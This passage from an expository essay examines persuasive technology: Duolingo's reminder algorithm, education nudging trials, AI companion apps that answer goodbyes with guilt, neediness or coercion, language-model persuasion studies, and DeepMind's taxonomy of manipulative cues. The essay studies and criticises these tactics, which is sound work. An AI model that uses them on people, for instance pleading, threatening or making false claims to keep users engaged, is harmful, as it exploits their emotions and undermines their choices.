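Here r₁ is the share who completed a lesson after this message, and r₀ is the share among the comparable learners. Suppose that 40.8 percent practise after a streak message and 40 percent of similar learners practise after something else. The score is 0.02. If "Time for Spanish" gets 10.4 percent of a different group to practise, against 10 percent for other messages, it scores 0.04. It is the better message, even though far fewer people practise after receiving it. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

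Repetition causes another difficulty. A standard bandit finds the best option and keeps using it, but Duolingo's data confirmed that messages worked better when they were new to the learner. The program therefore subtracts a penalty from any message the learner has seen, and the penalty fades with time:

adjusted score = score − g × 0.5^(d/h)

The number of days since the learner last saw the message is d, the size of the penalty at the start is g, and h is the number of days it takes to halve. The engineers borrowed this curve from their model of how people forget vocabulary. With g at 0.02 and h at 15 days, "Time for Spanish" recovers like this against "Hi, it's Duo", which scores 0.03 and which the learner has never seen:

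| Days since "Time for Spanish" | Penalty | "Time for Spanish" | "Hi, it's Duo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.030 |

Duolingo's program, like the fitness program, explores by sometimes sending a lower-scoring message. It uses a rule called softmax, which makes each message's chance of being sent proportional to e^(score/τ), so a larger τ means more exploring. On day 1, the program would send "Hi, it's Duo" about 71 percent of the time if τ were 0.01, and almost every time if τ were 0.001.

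Pike-Burke and Grunewalder (2019) point out in *Recovering Bandits* that methods for this kind of problem need to plan ahead. Sending a strong message today reduces its later effect, so it may be better to save it for a day when the learner is about to give up. Duolingo's formula lowers a message's score after sending it but never saves a message for later.

In a live test, the new program increased the number of people using the app each day by 0.5 percent and the retention of new users by 2 percent. In an app with 10 million daily users, a 0.5 percent increase is 50,000 people. But the choice of message made very little difference to any one learner, much as the Delft group found with smokers.

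### The owl since 2020

That algorithm is no longer current, and later accounts describe changes to both the content and the frequency of the reminders. On a personal website, Hansen, an engineer who worked on Duolingo's notifications, describes two experiments. One delayed non-urgent notifications that would have arrived within 30 minutes of each other. The other stopped sending certain notifications to learners who had already practised that day, which cut the total by more than 11 million notifications a day. Both increased the number of daily users. Even a company that cares only about use may therefore have reasons to interrupt people less.

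According to an outside analysis by Deconstructor of Fun, the app sends at most two notifications a day, which are either routine reminders or "save" messages sent when the learner is about to lose something. One example, "Your 36 day streak ends in 10 minutes," appeals to both scarcity and the learner's past commitment.

In 2026 Duolingo also made it easier to recover a lost streak. According to the Substack writer maruamru777, who relays a trade-press report, a promotion called Streak Revival let people who had once kept a streak of at least 30 days restore their longest one by completing three lessons in June. Duolingo said tens of thousands of learners had asked on social media for their streaks back. Its executives also described the promotion as a chance to bring back lapsed users and show them new features.

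Duolingo has also made a concession on interruptions inside the app. Users complained that the screens after each lesson, such as those offering outfits for their avatars, got in the way of learning. In November, Steele (2026) reported in *Duolingo will let you opt out of event screens and start lessons* that the company planned to test an opt-out with a small group and extend it in December. The opt-out is useful, but it doesn't change the owl's reminders.

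### What a completed lesson leaves out

A bandit algorithm gets better at producing whatever its designers reward. Duolingo's reward requires the person to finish a lesson, so it is closer to learning than time spent in the app would be. But the program gets the same reward whether a learner taps through the easiest lesson just before midnight to save a streak or struggles with the subjunctive for half an hour. It can also be rewarded for a message that only moves someone's practice from the evening to lunchtime.

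The reward doesn't depend on how the reminder made the person feel. Duolingo acknowledges in its post that most people have probably swiped a reminder away and felt a bit guilty. If guilt produces more lessons, the program will choose the messages that cause it more often, even if nobody intended it to.

*Is now a good time?*, by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, describes a system that decided when Twitter should send people notifications. They note that sending too many may lead users to turn notifications off, and their system improved user retention in a live experiment. Optimizing for retention discourages notifications that would annoy people enough to drive them away, but not those that would annoy them slightly less.

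Duolingo already models how well its learners remember words, so it could in principle base the reward for a reminder on what the learner recalls a month later. This signal would be slow and extremely noisy, because a single notification can do little for anyone's vocabulary. But it would show whether messages that help learners keep their streaks also teach more Spanish than messages that tell learners which words they are about to forget.

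### Do reminders help people learn?

Trials in education suggest that a programme can increase students' engagement without increasing their learning. *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging* (Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2019) reports five years of trials with nearly 25,000 students on three campuses. The students received online exercises, text messages and coaching. Some of the coaching increased study time and improved mental health, but none of the programmes significantly improved academic results, even for students at greater risk of dropping out.

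Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, which covered a quarter of a million students in 247 online courses. Exercises that helped students plan their study increased activity in the first few weeks but not the share who finished the course. The researchers had expected medium to large effects, based on earlier, smaller trials. Measuring success after two hours, or even two weeks, would have made the exercises look much more effective than they were.

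*Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2022) found that students at Georgia State University were more likely to earn at least a B in a course when a chatbot texted them about its assignments and materials. Unlike a reminder such as "Time for Spanish", those texts told students about particular work they had to do. Grades depend partly on handing work in, so some of the improvement may reflect better organisation rather than more knowledge.

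*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023) reports seven studies of streaks. People were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an intact streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same amount. A streak can therefore discourage a learner who misses a day for a good reason, such as illness. The studies measured whether people continued, so they don't show how much streaks help people learn.

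Together, the trials give good reason to expect reminders to increase activity somewhat, but much weaker reason to expect them to increase learning. The evidence that guilt helps is weaker still. The most detailed test of emotional appeals in a commercial type of app comes from software that doesn't teach.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A companion app lets people chat with an artificial character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Many users say goodbye before closing it, as they would to a person. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) quotes Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School as saying that these users have volunteered that they are about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use this information.

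De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how common goodbyes were. Goodbyes appeared in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12 percent in two sets of conversations with newer AI companions. On some services, they appeared in more than half of long conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular apps, using the language model GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. The abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although only the apps' replies were real.

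| App | Replies that the researchers classed as manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37.4 percent leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the average is about 31 percent.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer (21 percent), demanded an answer (20 percent), promised something the user would miss by leaving (16 percent) or described physically holding the user back (13 percent). A few ignored the goodbye. The largest category is also the most debatable, since polite hosts also say "You're leaving already?" to their guests. Two of the paper's authors classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly, which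 shows that the categories were clear but doesn't establish that every reply in them was manipulative.

The audit also does not show that anybody designed these replies to retain users. The researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and Character.ai advertises characters that its users create. A jealous boyfriend character may be clingy because somebody wrote him that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. If it is a side effect, the app would have a set of cues that benefit the company, but no deliberate rule for choosing among them.

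### How long people stayed

To test whether the replies worked, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, on GPT-4. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes. A pop-up then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six prepared messages. Participants could then leave through a prominent "End Conversation" button or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for each extra minute but did not know this in advance.

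In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange with a fictional companion and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The last column of the table comes from that group.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
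| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell (p < 0.001 for each). The headline fourteenfold increase is in the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" hook. It is so large mainly because hardly anyone in the neutral group sent a message. In absolute terms, the hook added about three messages and 80 seconds.

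Part of this gain may have little to do with emotion. "Goodbye and take care" gives a person nothing to answer, but someone who wants to hear the "one more thing" may have to ask for it. The experiment had no group in which Jessie asked a friendly, harmless question, such as what the person was doing that evening, so it is hard to separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of any reply that invites another. The participants also said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, so they were not necessarily trying to leave. However, they had no known financial reason to stay, and many who sent further messages clearly did want to go. In a sample of 250 such conversations, about three quarters of people said again that they were leaving.

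People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger. The researchers asked participants how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt just after Jessie's reply, then tested which feelings statistically accounted for the longer chats. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger accounted for extra messages and words after all five replies but not for extra time, which is consistent with people sending short retorts such as "Are you threatening me?". Enjoyment did not account for any of the increase. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat. It raised curiosity by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale but did not raise enjoyment.

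Guilt did not explain the effect either, which weakens the case for using a crying molecule to keep pupils working. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt may need a longer relationship to have an effect. More than half of the sampled replies to Jessie's neediest message were courteous, and some participants tried to reassure the software as they left.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) followed 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants described companions that claimed to need their care and begged for their love, and one that threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to establish how common such appeals are, but they can become far more extreme than anything in Jessie's script.

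### What it cost the companies

De Freitas and colleagues argue that these tactics are risky for firms, and the survey supports this for the crude ones. People who read the coercive or needy replies were much more inclined to abandon the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit. But they were reacting to a few lines of text, and the study did not follow real customers to see whether they left.

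The hook did not do significantly worse than the neutral reply on any of these measures, although it had kept people longest. The comparison may slightly favor the hook, because the neutral reply was a rather cold "Okay. That's all for now". Readers rated the hook as more manipulative than that reply, but apparently not enough to object. In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas describes such tactics as particularly pernicious because people are bad at detecting them. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive an intent to manipulate. A company that follows its engagement figures and complaints would therefore probably drop the begging and keep the hook.

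The companies' public answers have been brief. In *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye* (Wired, 2025), Will Knight reported that Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks. Character.ai said it had not reviewed the study. In *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, a February 2026 MindSite News interview on other matters, Replika's founder was asked whether charging for intimate relationships tied users more closely to the app, and said yes, "like with any big product". Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) acknowledges that Character.ai has added some user protections under public and legal pressure, but calls them "too little, too late". None of these statements describes a change in how an app responds to a goodbye.

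Most American chatbot bills would not require one, since, according to Karpas, they focus on reminding users that they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects there that almost all users already know this. Luria also co-wrote a taxonomy of 37 "dark patterns" in chatbots, meaning designs that steer users toward the company's interest. The taxonomy covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as companions, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*.

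### The owl and the companion compared

Duolingo and the companion apps both profit when people stay, but they differ in how far the user's goal overlaps with the company's. In *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI* (Javed, 2026), von Ahn says the idea behind the app was to give everyone access to education. A learner who responds to a reminder from the owl gets at least a lesson. People who stayed with Jessie for "one more thing" chatted for another minute or so, but they did not report looking forward to it any more than the control group did.

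De Freitas's earlier research found that companion apps reduce loneliness, and a lonely person may welcome a reason to keep talking. This supports offering company to people who want it, but it is a poor defence of pressuring someone who has just said they want to stop. Flourish shows that an app can do without such pressure, although one app is not enough to tell whether its legal form, its focus on wellness or something else made the difference.

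Consent also differs between practice reminders and a companion app's pleas to stay. Someone who turns on reminders has asked for help because they expect to forget to practice or not feel like it, so the reminders support a decision they already made. That consent covers the reminders more clearly than it covers messages that use guilt. It also weakens if the learner ignores the reminders for months, because they may have changed their mind about learning Spanish. Companion app users have given no comparable permission for the app to plead with them when they say goodbye. They may have chosen an affectionate character, and a few may enjoy a possessive one, but the plea goes against what they have just said they want to do.

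The owl's reminders are easy to silence because a phone's settings can block an app's notifications without blocking its lessons. The phone has no separate setting for the goodbye reply, which is part of the conversation the person came for. A user can avoid that reply by closing the app without saying goodbye. But in the researchers' data, the people who had exchanged the most messages were the most likely to say goodbye, so those who use a companion most also give it the most chances to ask them to stay.

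## Language models: choosing cues without an explicit learner model

Duolingo's owl and the fitness service both chose from prewritten messages. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instead writes each reply piece by piece, repeatedly predicting what text should come next. When a smoker tells a chatbot "I slipped again last night", the reply might contain a statistic, praise or a question, but nobody has written a rule for choosing among them.

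A language model's choice of cue depends on its training, the prompt and the conversation. In training, the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers then adjust it toward the kind of reply they want. The prompt contains instructions that a company places before the conversation, such as "you are an encouraging health coach". The conversation adds whatever the user has revealed so far. A developer can edit the prompt quickly but can't tell from it what the model will write when, for example, a user refuses for the third time.

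Language models also have no explicit learner model. The Persuasive Teachable Agent had a motivation score and Sam had three yes-or-no answers, so a critic could check them. A language model may respond to signs that a person is tired or reluctant, but it has no entry labelled "motivation" that anybody could correct.

Training can still produce something that works like a rule for choosing cues. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked four models to persuade other models of false statements, such as the claim that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. Without instructions on which strategy to use, the models repeated a few tactics, and even the best persuader struggled to succeed half the time. Telling them to use a particular strategy, such as scarcity or repetition, often helped, but no strategy was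 best for every subject.

The researchers then trained three of the models on the results. For each false statement, they paired a message that had worked with one that had failed, and adjusted the model to make messages like the successful one more likely. Afterwards the models used a wider range of strategies without instructions and persuaded more often. The listeners were also models, so these choices might not work on people. The rule for choosing strategies exists only as small changes to billions of numbers inside the model, so nobody can read it as they could read Sam's table of eight entries.

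### What models do without being asked to persuade

Most people who consult a chatbot want information or advice, and its developers haven't told it to persuade them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined which persuasive techniques chatbots use anyway. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations, and turned each post into a question. A simulated user put each question to a chatbot and replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or telling anecdotes. Five models were each tested with a minimal prompt and with an instruction to be persuasive, which gave 6,000 conversations.

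With the minimal prompt, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique. Logical appeals were the most common, appearing in 68.9 percent of replies, followed by framing (presenting the facts in a particular light) at 34.3 percent.

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because Poungpeth and colleagues define persuasion very broadly. They count an explanation of how nicotine patches work as a logical appeal, so almost any competent answer to "how do patches work?" would qualify. Logical appeals were also most common, at 82 percent, in conversations based on the forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers warn that a technique can be present in a message without making it persuasive.

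What changed the mix of techniques is more interesting. In the mental health conversations, encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies, compared with 19.6 percent overall. The user's style mattered much less. Models paid more compliments to users who told anecdotes and gave more evidence to users who asked factual questions, but logical appeals stayed on top whether the user was cheerful, hurt or argumentative. The mix therefore depended mostly on the subject, whereas a persuasion profile would vary it by person. (The users were simulated, though, and a real person in distress may give stronger signals than a model that someone has told to vent.)

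The cues also varied by model. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11 percentage points more often than the average of the five models, and Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9 points more often than average. Someone who switches chatbots therefore gets a different mix of cues, perhaps without either company planning it.

The instruction to persuade increased the use of framing by 18 points. The share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21 percent to 3.7 percent. In the ELM's terms, these replies are the most likely to increase elaboration, so a good tutor would want to keep them, but one short prompt removed most of them.

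Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, only 63.4 percent contained a persuasion technique, and only 22.6 percent contained a logical appeal. The commenters relied more than the models did on negative emotions and the experience of non-experts. A few also made threats, which the models never did.

Some of this gap may come from the annotation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models under study, labelled all the replies, with up to three techniques for each. Only about 58 percent of the techniques it named in the chatbot replies matched the labels of human experts. On another measure, its accuracy was 98 percent for chatbot replies but 73 percent for Reddit comments, so it may have missed more techniques in the comments. Length may also contribute to the gap, since a short comment has less room for a technique than several paragraphs from a chatbot.

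Whether a message persuades through the ELM's central or peripheral route depends on what the reader does with it. A tired reader who accepts five tidy paragraphs because they look thorough has taken the peripheral route, even if the paragraphs are logical. Poungpeth and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that human persuasion leans toward the peripheral route and model persuasion concentrates on the central route.

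### Persuading people without working out what they want

Designers of persuasion agents have usually assumed that an agent must learn something about a person before trying to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with a game. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of what they believe and want. "Planning" theory of mind means using that understanding to change somebody's mind, as a salesperson does by asking questions before making an offer.

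In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader can see all nine effects, but the target can't see four of them at the start. The researchers designed each game so that learning two particular effects would persuade the target, while learning all of them would lead it to choose a proposal the persuader didn't want.

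Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target, who likes speed, safety and public trust, starts out preferring C. The persuader can win the game by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if it also reveals that B increases both speed and public trust, the target will choose B and the persuader will lose.

The persuader could see what the target valued and already knew in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask about or infer this in the "hidden" condition. The persuaders were either people or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They faced three kinds of target: a bot that responded only to relevant facts, people playing a role with assigned values, and people acting on their own views. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

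| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, where o3 could not see the bot's values, it did no better than a player who reveals facts at random. It asked fewer questions about the target than human persuaders did (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). When it could see the bot's values, it easily outperformed the humans.

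The same talkative approach worked on human targets. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game about what the target knew or wanted, yet won about half the games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts it revealed would have persuaded the bot in only 2 percent of games. People often volunteered what they cared about, so o3 had less need to ask. Also, when two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, whereas people may have been willing to go along with the persuader. Judged by their assigned values, the role-players virtually never chose worse than the bot would have.

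The researchers acknowledge that o3's result against the bot might reflect trouble planning over several steps or dealing with an uncooperative partner, so it doesn't prove that o3 lacks a theory of mind. The result also covers only one model, and newer ones may ask better questions.

The experiments with people were small, partly because the researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice didn't fit the values the target had given in a survey. This removed more than half of the completed games with real views, and the 94 percent comes from 18 games. When the researchers relaxed the exclusions, the rise from 43 to 94 percent was no longer significant, but o3's lead over human persuaders in the revealed condition was significant.

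So o3 could persuade without a model of the person, but it tailored its argument well only when someone supplied one. A persuasion profile may therefore be more useful to a company with a language model than it was to the fitness service, because the language model can build a new argument around the profile.

### Personalisation and information

Researchers disagree about whether such tailoring makes much difference outside a game. An early study by Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages from language models had significantly more influence when they drew on a person's personality traits, political ideology or moral foundations, according to the summary in *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026).

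*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit in debates with simulated people. Ten models tried to change the views of clients who had detailed personal profiles. When the models could read the profile and plan around it, their persuasion scores rose by an average of 18 percent, or a little under one point on a nine-point scale. But the clients were played by a language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, using those same profiles, so they were bound to be sensitive to them. The same model also served as the judge. In a check with five human participants, scores from human and simulated clients correlated only moderately.

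The largest study with real people found much less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

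The study tested three kinds of personalisation. One put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, and the other two used such details in training, along with age, gender and politics. Together they added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and none added more than one point.

The content of the message mattered more. The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values). Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing, which requires some idea of the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction.

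Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted for information, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The average correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval is wide (0.05 to 0.99) because the study compared only eight strategies.

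The team also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations with people to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models' starting effect of 7.3 points. A model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

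More information explains only part of this gain. The selected replies raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points at 0.30 points per claim. The rule must also have selected for something else, but a prediction score doesn't show what.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This is a problem for a tutoring or health-coaching program, because a program rewarded for changing minds gets the same reward whether its claims are true or false, and a person can hardly check 25 claims in a nine-minute chat.

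Information density also doesn't show which route people took. Somebody may weigh 25 claims and find them convincing, or may conclude that anyone with 25 facts must be right. Chaiken's experiment has the same ambiguity. In one of the political experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month, which suggests that some participants had thought about the arguments, although the study had no cue-only message for comparison.

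The results on personalisation conflict less than they seem to. Moore and colleagues designed their game so that a fact that persuades one target can dissuade another, which makes knowledge of the target decisive. In an argument about British politics, the same good fact may persuade most people. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave every model access to the conversation, so their "non-personalised" chatbot could still answer the objections a person raised. The 0.43 points measure the value of extra details beyond that. None of the three methods used a persuasion profile, so its value remains untested here.

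### The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model

Even when designers can't script what an agent says, they can control much of the information it works from. Vonschallen and colleagues build their Knowledge-based Persuasion Model (KPM) on this idea. It covers chatbots, avatars and robots that generate their own words, and divides the information available to them into self-knowledge, user-knowledge and context-knowledge. For example, the prompt for a robot that encourages patients to attend physiotherapy might describe the robot as assertive (self), give the patient's age as 85 (user) and list the benefits of physiotherapy (context).

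The model learned some of this knowledge in training ("embedded" knowledge), and some is supplied by the designer in the prompt or looked up by the agent ("situated" knowledge). Both kinds shape what the agent says and how it says it. The ELM covers only the final stage, in which the person forms attitudes toward the message and the agent that determine how far the persuasion succeeds.

The KPM is more useful as a checklist than as a theory. Its basic claim, that an agent's knowledge affects its behaviour, could hardly be false, because almost any change to a prompt changes the output. A designer needs to know which information has which effect. The KPM doesn't predict this, so it has to be found by experiment, and the first two experiments disagree.

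| Information added to the prompt | Physiotherapy dialogues, rated by 27 people | Live chats with 113 people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Assertive or expressive personality: medium effect | Confident, outgoing personality: no significant effect |
| User-knowledge | Age and former job: small effect | Demographics, attitudes and earlier chats: more persuasive |
| Context-knowledge | Time of day and benefits of physiotherapy: no significant effect | Details of the available options: more persuasive |

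In the live chats, people divided resources among options in fitness, nutrition and investment, and the researchers measured how closely they followed the agent's advice. Context probably helped in these chats because the model had no other source for the details of the options. Its training already covered the benefits of physiotherapy, so including them in the context changed little. Without the details it needed, the agent sometimes made up recommendations.

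For the physiotherapy study, Vonschallen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play a robot in 14 dialogues, each with different information in the prompt. The patient's lines were the same in every dialogue. The patient wasn't in the mood, still didn't want to go, then had a painful knee, and finally seemed to have the flu. Fixing these lines is a good way to study an unscripted agent, because any difference between the dialogues comes from the agent's side.

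The robot mostly showed empathy and described the benefits of physiotherapy. It stopped persuading in every dialogue once the patient mentioned the flu, but it was less consistent about the knee. Most versions suggested that an adjusted session might help, and three strongly recommended one, although nobody had told the model whether physiotherapy would be safe for this patient. After the second refusal, four versions pressed the patient to attend and four others already offered alternatives. Physiotherapists and caregivers had earlier advised the group that such an agent should try three times before giving up and never push when it might cause harm, which a few lines of hand-written rules could enforce.

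In the second part of the study, 27 Swiss adults rated how assertive and expressive every robot message from five of the dialogues was, and whether it would have convinced them. Perceived assertiveness was by far the best predictor of persuasiveness (a standardised coefficient of 0.74, against 0.18 for expressiveness). The researchers interpreted assertiveness as a peripheral cue.

That coefficient is probably inflated. One of the four questions on assertiveness asked whether the message was motivating, which is close to asking whether it was persuasive. The raters also judged the replies about the flu, in which the robot was no longer trying to get the patient to attend. A single dialogue represented each version of the prompt, so the effect of a lucky phrase could be mistaken for an effect of self-knowledge, although the researchers later generated each dialogue 100 times and found broadly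 similar wording. The raters were 36 years old on average and mostly had good memories of physiotherapy, so they are poor stand-ins for a reluctant 85-year-old.

The group has applied the same approach to motivating students. In *Knowledge-Based Design Requirements for Generative Social Robots in Higher Education*, Vonschallen, Oberle and colleagues (2026) used interviews that included students and teachers to work out what a teaching robot should know. *Teachy Mini* (2026) describes a robot based on this idea and a preliminary evaluation of it. Under the KPM, designers should give an agent the knowledge that leads to responsible behaviour and restrict knowledge it could use to manipulate, whether it works with students or patients. The invented advice in the live chats suggests that they should be careful about what they restrict, since a tutor that doesn't know a student's insecurities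 is less able to exploit them, but one that doesn't know the syllabus is just less reliable.

### A second agent that gives in

A company can also add a second language model to the conversation and use its behaviour as social proof. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people in Japan. A GPT-4.1 persuader agent argued for healthier eating over five turns. In three of the four groups, a second agent, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener and raised doubts at first. In two of these groups, Yuu began agreeing with the persuader on the third turn.

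The designers fixed the cue and its timing in advance by switching Yuu's prompt at the third turn, so the model chose only the wording. Yuu would have agreed at that point however weak the arguments were, so its agreement gave the participants no evidence about whether the advice was good.

Among participants who first chatted with Yuu about their habits, those who saw Yuu give in changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw Yuu hold out. People's own acceptance also jumped on the turn when Yuu agreed. In a practice task before the conversation, participants had to judge whether an agent in sample dialogues had accepted the persuasion. This drew their attention to the same cue and may have strengthened its effect.

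The fourth group, who talked to the persuader alone, is the comparison that matters to a designer. The reported differences imply that, compared with this group, people changed by about 0.27 points more when a friendly Yuu gave in, and about 0.16 points less when Yuu gave in without the introductory chat. Neither difference was statistically significant. The clearer finding is that people who saw Yuu hold out changed by 0.36 points less than those who had only the persuader. A second agent that voices the user's doubts might therefore protect people from a pushy persuader, though a company that wants to sell something has little reason to provide one.

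## Google DeepMind's test of manipulative cues on 10,101 people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment on cues that most people would call underhand, such as guilt, fear and false promises. Its researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from late 2025, try to change people's minds about public policies, investments and food supplements. They measured how many people changed their minds, and in the policy conversations they also counted the cues. In those conversations, the model used more than three times as many of these cues when told to manipulate people, but it was little or no more persuasive.

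### Process harm and outcome harm

The experiment's terms come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation, which philosophers disagree about how to define, here means exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Rational persuasion and manipulation often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames a client about their body.

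Process harm comes from how a person is influenced. The shamed client suffered it even if they end up fitter, because the coach bypassed their judgement. Outcome harm is the damage that results from the influence, and honest persuasion can also cause it. For example, a program might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that technology companies have focused on harmful outcomes, for instance by blocking text that encourages self-harm. But outcomes are hard to foresee, since advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. The researchers also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because people whose biases have been exploited are more likely to make bad choices.

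The 2026 experiment uses propensity, which is how often the model's responses contain a manipulative cue, as an indicator of process harm. It uses efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, as a rough proxy for outcome harm. The proxy is rough because someone the model persuades to choose the safer of two investments has changed their mind without being harmed.

### The eight cues

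The 2024 taxonomy groups the features that make a model persuasive under six mechanisms:

- trust and rapport, such as flattery or agreeing with whatever the user says;
- anthropomorphism, such as a human name or a display of feelings;
- personalisation, such as adapting to the user's views or personality;
- deception and lack of transparency, such as false claims of expertise;
- manipulative strategies, such as threats or gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or sanity);
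- alteration of the choice environment, such as a convenient default or cherry-picked facts.

With help from outside experts, the researchers drew up a list of eight cues, which mostly correspond to the fifth mechanism. In the invented examples below, a chatbot sells a sleep supplement.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Your children suffer when you're this tired." |
| Appeal to fear | "One more bad night could kill you." |
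| Othering and maligning | "Only lazy, ignorant people object to supplements." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "Doctors and newspapers never tell you the truth about sleep." |
| Doubt in one's perception | "You only think you slept well." |
| False promise | "You'll never have a bad night again." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone your age takes it. Don't be the odd one out." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "Decide now, because there are only two packets left." |

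Some of these resemble cues in ordinary use. Conformity pressure is similar to Cialdini's social proof, and the water molecule's tears would probably count as an appeal to guilt. The written definition of false urgency covers pressing people to decide by emphasising a limited time, but does not require the limit to be false. Even an accurate warning from Duolingo that a streak is about to end might therefore qualify.

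### Nine studies

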